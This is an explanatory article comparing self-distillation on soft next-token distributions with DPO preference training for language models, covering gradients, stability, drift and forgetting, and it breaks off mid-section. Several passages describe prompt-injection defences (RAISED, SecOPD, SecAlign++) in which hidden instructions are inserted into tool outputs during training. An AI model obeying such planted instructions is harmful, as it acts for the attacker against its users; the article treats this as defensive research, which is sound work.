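# Training a language model on its own soft output distributions or on preference pairs: stability, overfitting and the choice of target

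## What are the two kinds of training target?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of text, then train it further on much less data so that it follows instructions, keeps to a style, resists manipulation or absorbs new facts.

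Training starts from an existing checkpoint, the base model, which may already have had instruction training. Two kinds of training target are common. One is a full probability distribution over the next token, often produced by the same model when given a better prompt, an approach usually called self-distillation. The other is a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one labeled as better. The best-known loss for preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). A distribution specifies what the model should predict at every position, whereas a preference pair specifies only which of two whole answers is better, not how probable either should be.

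### Logits, hard targets and soft targets

The last layer of the network outputs one unbounded score per token, the logit. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network's weights, which changes the logits and therefore the probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising a single logit lowers the probability of every other token. Softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so no token's probability is exactly zero.

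A hard target is a single token that the training treats as the correct output. A soft target is a full distribution over next tokens that the model has to match. Suppose a model is about to open an email and gives "Hello" a probability of 0.60, "Hi" 0.30, "Dear" 0.09 and everything else together 0.01. The standard loss for both kinds of target is cross-entropy,

H = −Σ target(v) · log model(v)

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. If the hard target is "Hi", every term but one vanishes and the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats. It falls to zero only if the model puts all its probability on "Hi". Now take a soft target that gives the same four outcomes 0.50, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01. The loss is 1.00 nats and its lowest possible value is 0.98, which the model reaches by matching the target exactly. Both targets favour "Hi" more than the model does, but the soft one is satisfied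 by a small shift, while the hard one keeps pulling until "Hello" and "Dear" have all but gone.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the hard-target loss at every position of a written answer. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) defines it as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of output sequences. The answers may come from a person, a stronger model or the base model itself. The training data record only the tokens in those answers, not the alternatives that would have worked equally well. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a cause of overfitting, since most questions have several valid answers and the loss rewards reproducing one of them word for word. Developers can sample many answers to the same question so that the differences average out,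 but this takes more compute.

### Forward and reverse KL

In the email example, 0.98 of the 1.00 nats of cross-entropy are the target's entropy, which measures its own uncertainty. The remaining 0.02 nats are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between target and model. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert derives the general rule that cross-entropy equals the target's entropy plus the KL. Since training cannot change the entropy of a fixed target, minimizing the cross-entropy also minimizes the KL.

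KL divergence can be taken in two directions, which behave differently. Here the teacher, t, is the distribution that supplies the target, and the student, s, is the model being trained.

Forward KL = Σ t(v) · log( t(v) / s(v) )

Reverse KL = Σ s(v) · log( s(v) / t(v) )

Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, and reverse KL averages over the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "Monday" and "Tuesday" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. It is large because the teacher puts half its probability on "Tuesday", to which the student gives only 0.01. The reverse KL is 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats, because the "Tuesday" term is weighted by only 0.01. As the student's probability for "Tuesday" approaches zero, the forward KL grows without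 limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

If the two distributions are swapped, so that the teacher is nearly certain of "Monday" and the student is undecided, the two values swap as well, with forward KL at 0.64 and reverse KL at 1.61. Forward KL therefore penalizes a student most for leaving out what the teacher considers likely, while reverse KL penalizes it most for producing what the teacher considers unlikely. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds that reverse KL disregards teacher modes that the student does not visit.

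Agarwal and colleagues also warn that, under forward KL, a student too small to represent a large teacher's full distribution may cover it by spreading probability onto tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. This is less of a concern in self-distillation, where teacher and student are the same size, although a student that lacks the teacher's prompt can still lack the information needed to match the teacher's distribution.

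### Self-distillation

In ordinary distillation the teacher is a different and usually stronger model, while in self-distillation it is a copy of the student that sees a different prompt. Kujanpää and colleagues use a single network as both student and teacher. They add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, which is switched on for the student and off for the teacher. Because the adapter starts at zero, the two are identical before the first update.

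If the teacher and student have identical prompts, their distributions coincide, so the KL and its gradient are zero and the student learns nothing. The training signal comes entirely from what the teacher's prompt adds or omits. Kujanpää and colleagues express this through mutual information: averaged over contexts, the forward KL equals the amount by which reading the context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Strictly, this holds for a student that already predicts the average of the teacher's predictions across those contexts. When the context varies between examples and the student's prompt gives no clue to it, no student can do better than predict that average.

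Giving both copies the same prompt is still useful once training on other examples has changed the student. A KL term on ordinary prompts then pulls the student back towards where it started, and Kujanpää and colleagues add such a term to prevent forgetting.

Developers create the difference between the prompts in three common ways. The oldest is to give the teacher a context and withhold it from the student. *When Context Returns* (2026) lists system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) and task hints as typical cases. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote the loss as the forward KL from the initial model with the context C in its prompt to the trained model without it. They also explained why fine-tuning on the text of C would not achieve the same thing. A model with the numbers 1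 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on those numbers will not predict 64 at the start of a new text. This is because fine-tuning makes text like C more probable, while the aim was to predict what comes after C. The withheld context can also be a document. In an example from Kujanpää and colleagues, the teacher has the 2024 Olympics medal table in its prompt, both copies process a question about how many golds France won, and the student has to match the teacher's predictions over the answer without seeing the table.

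Another way is to give the student a corrupted prompt and take the target from the clean one. This suits defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that an AI agent reads. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) record the base model's next-token distributions along a successful run through a task. They then insert hidden instructions into the tool outputs that the student sees and train it to still produce the recorded distributions. The legitimate part of the tool output stays in place, so training doesn't push the student to ignore tool outputs in general. Some training examples contain no attack, and their target is the base model's own behaviour.

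In the remaining form, only the teacher receives feedback on an answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The prompt requests a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback reads "Don't include n." With this feedback added to its prompt, the same model recomputes the probability of each token in its existing answer. The probability hardly changes for most tokens but drops at the mistake. Training then moves the student towards the recomputed distributions, so tokens that are likelier with the feedback gain probability and the others lose it. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes the update in the same way. Hübotter and colleagues abbreviate their method as SDPO, but it involves no preference pairs and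 is not a variant of DPO. According to Lambert, the coding-tool company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by having a judge insert hints where a run had gone wrong and using the hinted continuation as the target.

The teacher's weights can stay frozen at the base model, as in the work of Dhouib and colleagues, or follow the student's as it trains. Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher follow the student slowly, either by using a running average of the student's weights or by mixing the current teacher with the initial one.

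### Who writes the training text

Each soft target depends on a prefix, the text before the position being predicted. Training is on-policy when the current model has just written the prefix, and off-policy when the prefix comes from another source or an earlier checkpoint. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* that one formula covers both. The loss measures the divergence between teacher and student at every position of an answer, and the methods differ only in whether the teacher or the student wrote the answer.

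Off-policy text is easy to reuse, and if the teacher generated it, the extra context influences the whole text. But after training, the student must continue from its own text, which may look unlike anything in the training data, and an early mistake can lead to more. On-policy training removes this mismatch but requires generating new text throughout training. Talaei and colleagues also point out that once the student has generated a generic opening, a teacher given the same opening often predicts much the same continuation and so provides little correction.

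All three ways of varying the prompt can be used with either source of text. *SecOPD* (2026) is an on-policy counterpart to the off-policy training of Dhouib and colleagues. In SecOPD, the model answers an attacked prompt, and its initial version scores the answer's tokens given the clean prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does the same for a withheld context.

The source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices, though descriptions of these methods tend to tie on-policy text to reverse KL and off-policy text to forward KL. Lambert presents the switch from forward to reverse KL as a consequence of sampling from the student, which is right when the loss uses only the one token that the student sampled at each position. A program that has both full distributions can compute either KL exactly at any prefix, regardless of the prefix's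 source. Agarwal and colleagues and Talaei and colleagues both define their on-policy losses with forward KL. Effects attributed to one of these choices are sometimes due to the other.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect such pairs, which is to sample two answers to each prompt from the base model, have people mark the better one, and keep the labelled pairs as a fixed dataset. The data are on-policy at the first training step and become off-policy as the model moves away from its base. Developers often use public preference data instead, with answers written by other models, so the pairs are off-policy from the start.

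The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βm)

The margin m is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's, where each change is the log-probability under the model in training minus that under the frozen base model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The developer sets the positive constant β in advance. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

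Suppose the base model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 nats and the rejected answer −40, so that the rejected answer is about seven times as likely. When training starts, the model is identical to the base model, so both differences are zero and m is zero. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, as it is for every pair at the start, whichever answer is more likely under the base model. After some training steps, the chosen answer is at −41 and the rejected one at −43. The chosen answer has gained 1 nat and the rejected one has lost 3, so m = 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1, βm is 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as the rejected one, but the loss has fallen by only about a quarter.

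The loss would fall to 0.13 only when m reached 20, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by nearly 500 million relative to the base model. With β = 0.5, a margin of 4 gives the same loss. With a small β, the loss therefore keeps falling noticeably at margins where a larger β would already have brought it close to zero. The loss never reaches zero at a finite margin.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. DPO replaces each answer's reward with β times its log-ratio to the base model. The probability of the annotator's label is then σ(βm), and the loss is the cross-entropy of that label. In this sense DPO also has a hard target, though it is the outcome of a comparison rather than a token. In theory, the training aims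 at a distribution over answers, the base model reweighted by reward, but DPO never computes it.

In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert reduces the computation to four lines of code, which need only the total log-probabilities of the two answers under two models. Self-distillation uses far more numbers. The models of Askell and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a 100-token answer comes with 100 distributions of that size, while a preference pair comes with one binary label. These counts exaggerate the difference in information, because the teacher and student may already agree at most positions, and the student learns nothing from the distributions there. Still, the distributions often show where in an answer the fault lies, which the label does not.

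Developers can sometimes use either kind of target for the same problem. In a defence against prompt injection, a preference pair ranks an answer to the user's real request above one that obeys the hidden instruction. Dhouib and colleagues observe that one such defence, SecAlign++, takes its chosen answers from the base model. But its loss ranks those answers above the rejected ones on prompts that contain an attack, and never compares the model's predictions on clean prompts with those it made before training.

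### Origins

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced "soft targets" as a way to compress a large classifier, or an average of several, into a small one. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times greater than its chance of being a carrot, and the label "BMW" leaves out the difference. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a single language model and named it context distillation. They wanted to keep the effect of a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, without the prompt taking up space in every conversation. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023 to replace a longer procedure,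 in which developers fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Lambert recalls that people took until about the autumn of that year to find data and settings with which DPO worked well, after which it spread widely through open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

### Stability, drift and unlikely tokens

Three properties matter when choosing between these targets. The first is stability, meaning how much the update varies from one batch to the next and whether a somewhat higher learning rate or a few hundred extra steps would ruin the result.

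Drift is the distance between the trained model's token distributions and the base model's. It matters most on prompts unrelated to the training. Dhouib and colleagues measure it in nats per token. They take the base model's answers to 500 ordinary questions, feed them through each trained checkpoint, and average the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over all positions, in both directions.

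The third property is what happens to the tail, the thousands of tokens that get a very low probability at any given position. A single tail token hardly matters, but together they matter a good deal because the model samples many times in writing an answer. If the tail holds 1 per cent of the probability at each position, and the positions are independent, a 300-token answer has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one tail token.

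## How does each loss move token probabilities, and which gradient is steadier?

A loss changes a model through its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each logit increases. Training steps against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of tokens with positive entries and raises those of tokens with negative entries. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of one training step into three factors: the model's current predictions, how similarly the network treats the training text and some other text, and the gradient on the logits. Only the last depends on the choice of loss, so losses can be compared at a single position with a single set of logits.

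### Soft and hard targets at one position

Let p be the student's distribution at one position and q the teacher's. A small rise in token v's logit changes log p(v) at the rate 1 − p(v), and the log-probability of every other token at the rate −p(v). The student enters the forward KL only through −Σ q(u) · log p(u), so the gradient on v's logit is −q(v) · (1 − p(v)) from token v itself plus p(v) · (1 − q(v)) from all the others together. The sum simplifies to

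Forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

Every entry lies between −1 and 1, and all of them vanish once p equals q. For a hard target y, the teacher's distribution becomes e_y, which is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere:

Hard target: p(v) − e_y(v)

This gradient vanishes only when the model gives y a probability of 1. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning runs, where the logit gradients shrank as the target tokens' probabilities approached 1.

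In the email example, the student gives "Hello", "Hi", "Dear" and everything else, treated as a single fourth token, the probabilities p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01). The teacher gives them q = (0.50, 0.40, 0.09, 0.01). The soft gradient is (0.10, −0.10, 0, 0), which lowers the logit for "Hello" a little, raises the one for "Hi" by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged. If the training text is instead a sample from the teacher, it has a 1% chance of opening with the fourth token, and the hard-target gradient is then (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, −0.99). If the logits were free parameters and the learning rate were 1, one soft step would change the student's probabilities to about (0.56, 0.34, 0.09, 0.01). One hard step would change them to about (0.50, 0.34, 0.12, 0.04), quadrupling the fourth token's probability even though it already matched the teacher's.

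Other samples make up for this one. Averaged over a dataset, the gradient is p minus the distribution of tokens in the data, as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives, and for samples from the teacher that is again p − q. Hard targets sampled from q therefore have the same aim as the soft target, but they scatter around it. The variance, added up over the vocabulary, is the average squared distance between e_y and q, which works out as

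Sampling variance = 1 − Σ q(v)²

In the example, the variance is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The squared length of the soft gradient is 0.02, so it would take an average over about 29 independent samples to bring the variance down to that size. Because the variance does not depend on p, it is still 0.58 when the student already matches the teacher.

A soft target removes more noise when the teacher's probability is spread over more tokens. The variance is about 0.02 if the teacher gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, but 0.90 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. Soft targets therefore help most where several continuations are plausible, such as at the start of an answer or in the choice of an adjective, and very little in the middle of a long word.

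### Why repeated passes lead to memorising

Sampling noise averages out over a long run if the samples are fresh, but reusing the same few samples keeps their error in the target. Suppose a developer samples four emails from the teacher, and three open with "Hello" and one with "Hi". On every pass, the average gradient at the first position is p − (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). Training therefore raises the probability of "Hello" from 0.60 towards 0.75, even though the teacher's value is 0.50, and pushes "Dear" towards zero.

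The problem gets worse further into the answers, because few samples share a prefix after the first dozen tokens. Almost every prefix then has only one hard target, and the gradient there does not vanish until the model predicts that token with certainty. A model that does this at every position has memorised the answers. If the developer stores the full distribution q instead of the sampled token, the gradient at the same prefix vanishes when p = q, regardless of the number of passes over the data.

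*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) explains the advantage of soft labels in terms of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. A teacher's soft labels give a lower complexity than hard labels drawn from the same teacher. The result doesn't cover how a teacher's soft labels compare with the original human labels, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage when the teacher is poor.

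Soft targets do not remove other causes of overfitting. The training set still contains a limited number of prompts and prefixes, and a student can learn to match q on those without behaving sensibly elsewhere. The student also learns any mistakes in q, and reproduces them more closely with more passes over the data. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out that the choice of teacher adds randomness, since a different teacher would have supplied different labels. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) analyses ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a distillation term, including the case where the teacher is an earlier version of the student. It finds that the reduction in noise depends on how far the teacher is from the true optimum, and that for some parameter values distillation adds bias or increases the variance.

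### DPO's gradient

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m is −β · σ(−βm). The margin adds the log-probabilities of the chosen answer's tokens and subtracts those of the rejected answer's, so every token in the pair contributes a hard-target gradient of the kind derived above. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) writes out the result for a token y at its own position:

In the chosen answer: β · σ(−βm) · (p(v) − e_y(v))

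In the rejected answer: −β · σ(−βm) · (p(v) − e_y(v))

The base model affects the gradient only through m, a single number for the whole pair. The gradient does not compare p with the base model's distribution at each position, so no position has a distribution at which it stops changing. Even at the first step, when the model still matches the base model, the scale factor is β/2 rather than zero.

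*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the factor β · σ(−βm) as a learning rate that changes from pair to pair during training, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Its size at several margins is:

| Margin m (nats) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

A larger β makes the gradient larger at first but makes it fade much sooner. With β at 0.1, a pair still has more than half its initial weight in the gradient after its odds have shifted by a factor of more than 20,000 (a margin of 10). Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the σ weighting could make the model degenerate.

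The fading of the scale factor matters most for rejected tokens. In fine-tuning on a good answer, the vector p − e_y shrinks by itself as y becomes likely. For a rejected token y, the gradient entry for its own logit is the scale factor times 1 − p(y), and 1 − p(y) grows as the token becomes less likely. The update therefore slows only once the margin is large enough to shrink the scale factor, and by then much of the lost probability may have gone to tokens that appear in neither answer.

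The two answers in a pair often begin with the same words. The chosen and rejected terms are equal and opposite over that shared opening, so they cancel. At the first token where the answers differ, the p terms also cancel, leaving the scale factor times +1 on the rejected token, −1 on the chosen token and 0 on all the rest. If the chosen email opens with "Hi" and the rejected one with "Hello", the first gradient with β at 0.1 is (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as the soft gradient (0.10, −0.10, 0, 0). But the soft gradient gets weaker as the student approaches the teacher's 0.40 for "Hi" and would reverse if the student overshot. For a given margin, DPO pushes "Hi" equally hard whether its probability is 0.30 or 0.95. After the first differing token, the prefixes are different and nothing cancels.

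Answer length affects DPO's gradient because the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens and scales every token's gradient by the same factor. A rejected answer of 300 tokens contributes six times as many gradient vectors as a chosen answer of 50. The margin is also a sum. To reach a margin of 20 through the rejected answer alone, a 40-token answer has to lose an average of 0.5 nats per token, which cuts a typical token's probability by about two fifths. A 400-token answer has to lose only 0.05 nats per token, a cut of about 5 per cent. Small changes spread over a long answer can therefore reduce a pair's gradient to almost zero, while a short answer needs larger changes per token. Distillation losses usually average over an answer's tokens, which removes this dependence on length.

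The sampling argument also applies to the preference label. Suppose judges would split 60 to 40 over a pair. If the loss used that split as its target, the gradient would vanish at βm = 0.4, or a margin of 4 with β at 0.1. With a single recorded label, the gradient never vanishes at any finite margin, so repeated passes keep widening the margin even though the judges hardly agree.

### Where reverse KL is weak and where it is violent

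In the reverse KL, the student's probabilities appear both as weights and inside the logarithm. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, differentiate both and obtain

Reverse KL: p(v) · ( log(p(v)/q(v)) − KL )

where KL is the current value of the whole divergence. For the email opening this gives (0.096, −0.093, −0.002, 0.000), nearly the same as the forward gradient. When teacher and student almost agree, the direction of the KL makes little difference to the update.

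The direction of the KL divergence matters a lot when the student and teacher disagree. Suppose the student gives "Monday" and "Tuesday" 0.5 each, while the teacher gives "Tuesday" only a small probability δ. The reverse-KL gradient on each logit then has size ¼ · log((1 − δ)/δ). This is 1.15 at δ = 0.01 and 3.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶, whereas the forward-KL gradient never exceeds 0.5. The reverse gradient has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, and δ would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ before it reached 10. Most positions in a batch have gradients close to zero, so a few positions with strong disagreement can dominate an update.

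The opposite happens when a token has high probability under the teacher but almost none under the student. Suppose the teacher is evenly split and the student gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.0001. Both losses push "Tuesday" up, but the gradient is −0.50 for forward KL and only −0.0009 for reverse KL, because the student's tiny probability multiplies the whole reverse KL expression. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this limit. It notes that reverse KL has the same optimum and that updates at other positions may still make the token likelier, but that the direct signal is very slow within a fixed training budget.

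Piskorz and colleagues prove that if a network's logits respond to its weights at a bounded rate, the average forward-KL updates from two sources of training text differ at most in proportion to the distance between the sources' answer distributions. Reverse KL has no such bound in general, because a small change in the text may introduce a position with an enormous log-ratio, but it does have one if the log-ratios are limited. The forward-KL bound is weak in practice. Two models rarely write the same hundred-token answer, so the distance between their answer distributions is often close to its maximum. The bound therefore prevents the difference between the updates from exploding, but it does not predict equal results.

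### One sampled token instead of the full vocabulary

Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory, so many programs compute the loss from a single sampled token at each position. For forward KL, the program draws the token from the teacher, which gives the hard-target gradient above with all its noise. For reverse KL, it draws a token y from the student and uses

Sampled reverse KL: log(p(y)/q(y)) · (e_y(v) − p(v))

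which averages to the full reverse-KL gradient. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) notes that the corresponding estimate of the loss can be negative even though a KL never is, and traces the noise to the spread of the log-ratios. In the email example the true reverse KL is 0.023 nats, while the single-token estimate is 0.18 for "Hello", −0.29 for "Hi" and 0 for the other two.

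The gradient of sampled reverse KL is much less noisy there, with a variance of about 0.009 compared with 0.58 for hard targets. The noise disappears when p equals q, because every log-ratio is then zero. Sampled reverse KL is therefore noisy only far from the teacher, while hard targets are equally noisy at any distance.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, measured how unevenly the gradient is spread across tokens in real text. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one on hard mathematics problems. For each token, the absolute values of the entries in the sampled gradient add up to 2 · |log-ratio| · (1 − p(y)). This sum is large when the two models give the token very different probabilities and the student's probability is low. In text generated by the student after training,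 the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest log-ratios accounted for 54 per cent of the total, and the top 10 per cent for 75 per cent. According to Shao and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3, a large open model, clip the log-ratio to keep training stable.

Large gradients on surprising tokens are not necessarily harmful. Shao and colleagues did the opposite of clipping by giving unlikely tokens up to twice the weight. The small student's average accuracy on the AMC23 competition problems rose from 39.4 to 43.1 per cent, but a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on another competition set fell from 17.1 to 14.2 per cent. The main experiments used one random seed, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

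### Forward and reverse KL in training

Based on the gradients, forward KL should work with text from almost any source, while reverse KL should work better with text that the student wrote. Piskorz and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in September 2026, independently varying who wrote the text, the KL direction and the learning rate. The students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models, and the teachers were 8-billion-parameter Llama models that the researchers had first trained on each task. The three tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, in which the model has to combine three numbers to reach a target. Each run lasted 150 steps of 32 prompts and used the full-vocabulary KL. The learning rate was either 0.00001 or 0.00005, and the researchers ran every combination with three random seeds.

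Averaged over the three tasks, the best setting with student-written text reached 72 per cent accuracy and the best with teacher-written text 73 per cent. Forward KL scored between 71 and 73 per cent whichever model wrote the text and at both learning rates. Reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. The figures for the medical questions alone, on which the teacher scored 85.5 per cent, show more of the detail:

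| KL direction | Who wrote the text | Accuracy at rate 0.00001 (%) | Accuracy at rate 0.00005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Student | 67.0 | 55.7 |
| Forward | Teacher | 68.2 | 62.8 |
| Reverse | Student | 69.3 | 59.3 |
| Reverse | Teacher | 5.7 | 46.0 |

Reverse KL on the student's own text did slightly better than forward KL at both learning rates here. Its reputation for instability on this task comes from teacher-written text, where it learned almost nothing at the low rate. The vanishing gradient is one likely reason. Teacher-written text contains prefixes after which the student gives little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, and reverse KL hardly raises that probability. Increasing the learning rate fivefold raised accuracy from 5.7 to 46.0 per cent, which fits vanishing gradients better than exploding ones. The low-rate result also varied a lot between seeds, and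 it rose to 27.0 per cent when the researchers sampled the teacher's text at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. Forward KL was also more sensitive to the learning rate in this table than the three-task average suggests.

In a second experiment, on Countdown, the researchers generated the text from a blend of the two models' predictions and shifted the blend in steps from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. Forward KL stayed above 80 per cent accuracy throughout, and at the low learning rate its accuracy varied by only 5.2 points. Reverse KL improved markedly as the text became more student-like, but at the high learning rate it remained erratic and sometimes collapsed. Experiments with Qwen2.5 models produced the same contrast.

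The researchers sharpened the teacher's distributions, which probably worked against reverse KL. They divided the logits by 0.5, which squares the probabilities and then rescales them. A token with a thousandth of the top token's probability drops to a millionth of it, and the log-ratio that drives the reverse KL gradient grows. In self-distillation, the teacher and student start much closer together, so extreme ratios should be rarer than they were here.

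Piskorz and colleagues then repeated the Countdown comparison with sampled KL, drawing one new token at each position from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. Forward KL again worked well regardless of who wrote the text, while reverse KL was again less robust. Sampled forward KL is hard-target training with newly drawn targets, so sampling noise alone did not ruin the result. This fits the explanation above that the damage comes from memorising reused draws.

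### Clipping, Adam and the learning rate

All the main runs used gradient clipping, which scales an update down whenever the length of the full gradient exceeds a limit, here 1.0. In the clipped Countdown runs whose gradients Piskorz and colleagues plot, the length exceeded this limit at every recorded step. Reverse KL produced larger and more variable gradients than forward KL, with sharp spikes early on. Without clipping, reverse KL's accuracy dropped substantially, while forward KL still worked at the higher learning rates, especially on teacher-written text.

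They suggest an explanation based on Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A single spike in the gradient briefly moves the model in the wrong direction. It also inflates the average of squares, which fades far more slowly, so the corrections that follow are too small. At the study's settings, the average of squares gives nearly equal weight to every step of a 150-step run, so an early spike still affects it at the end. If the student writes its own training text, a bad update also makes the next batch of text worse.

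This division also limits what one can infer from the raw size of a gradient. If all of a loss's gradients double, Adam cancels most of the change. The small factor multiplying DPO's gradient, 0.05 at the start of training when β is 0.1, therefore does not make DPO's steps twenty times smaller than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The steps still depend on the relative weights of different pairs and on how quickly each pair's weight shrinks relative to recent gradients.

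The learning rate affected forgetting far more than the KL direction or the source of the text did. Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average score on seven unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding, instruction following and social reasoning. The average changed by at most 1.3 points at the low learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high one. On Countdown, forgetting grew steadily as the rate increased from 0.00001 to 0.00006. The low rate also left more of the weights almost unchanged, at 85 to 90 per cent compared with 52 to 60 per cent for the high rate. Forward KL reached about the same average accuracy at both rates, so it gained nothing from the higher one. Without clipping, the learning rate still had the largest effect, although forward KL on student-written text then caused unusually high forgetting.

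A stable final score can hide instability during training. When students trained with forward KL on their own text, that text became largely incoherent between steps 10 and 20, with both teacher and student close to uniform over the vocabulary late in each answer. The forward KL was small at those positions because the two distributions were equally uninformative, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. Training recovered from the beginning of each answer outwards, as better early tokens gave the teacher more coherent text to continue. By step 50, accuracy on the science questions was 37 per cent at a low sampling temperature, but it still collapsed at temperature 1.0.

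Text from the student helped in some tests. When Piskorz and colleagues tested the Countdown students on a harder four-number version, those trained on student-like text at the low rate did 10 to 15 per cent better than those trained on teacher-like text, under both KL directions. The advantage did not reliably last through further reinforcement learning. On longer mathematics answers, averaging 622 tokens, reverse KL on student-written text at the low rate was the most accurate setting, although the researchers ran each setting only once and reported its best checkpoint. They did not test preference pairs, and no student had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

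The source of the text and the KL direction also affected which of the teacher's behaviors the student learned. In another single-run test, the teacher's prompt contained a worked solution and an instruction to reason in Spanish. Students learned to use Spanish in nearly every setting, but those trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly continued in English. After an English prefix, the student gives a Spanish word almost no probability, so reverse KL barely raises it, and the teacher still assigns reasonable probability to an English continuation.

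## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so very different probabilities for the two answers can give the same loss. In the earlier example with a margin of 4, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose from −42 to −41 nats. If it had fallen to −52 and that of the rejected answer to −54, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

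In real training runs, the average log-probability of the chosen answers often falls even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, and how much this matters depends on which ones.

### When both log-probabilities fall

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the network's weights, and g_l the gradient of the rejected answer's (w and l stand for winner and loser). One step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the weights by C · (g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times the scale factor β · σ(−βm). If the step is small, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

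Change in chosen: C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Change in rejected: C · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The margin changes by the difference between the two, C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these formulas and uses "gradient entanglement" to mean that each answer's change depends on the other answer's gradient.

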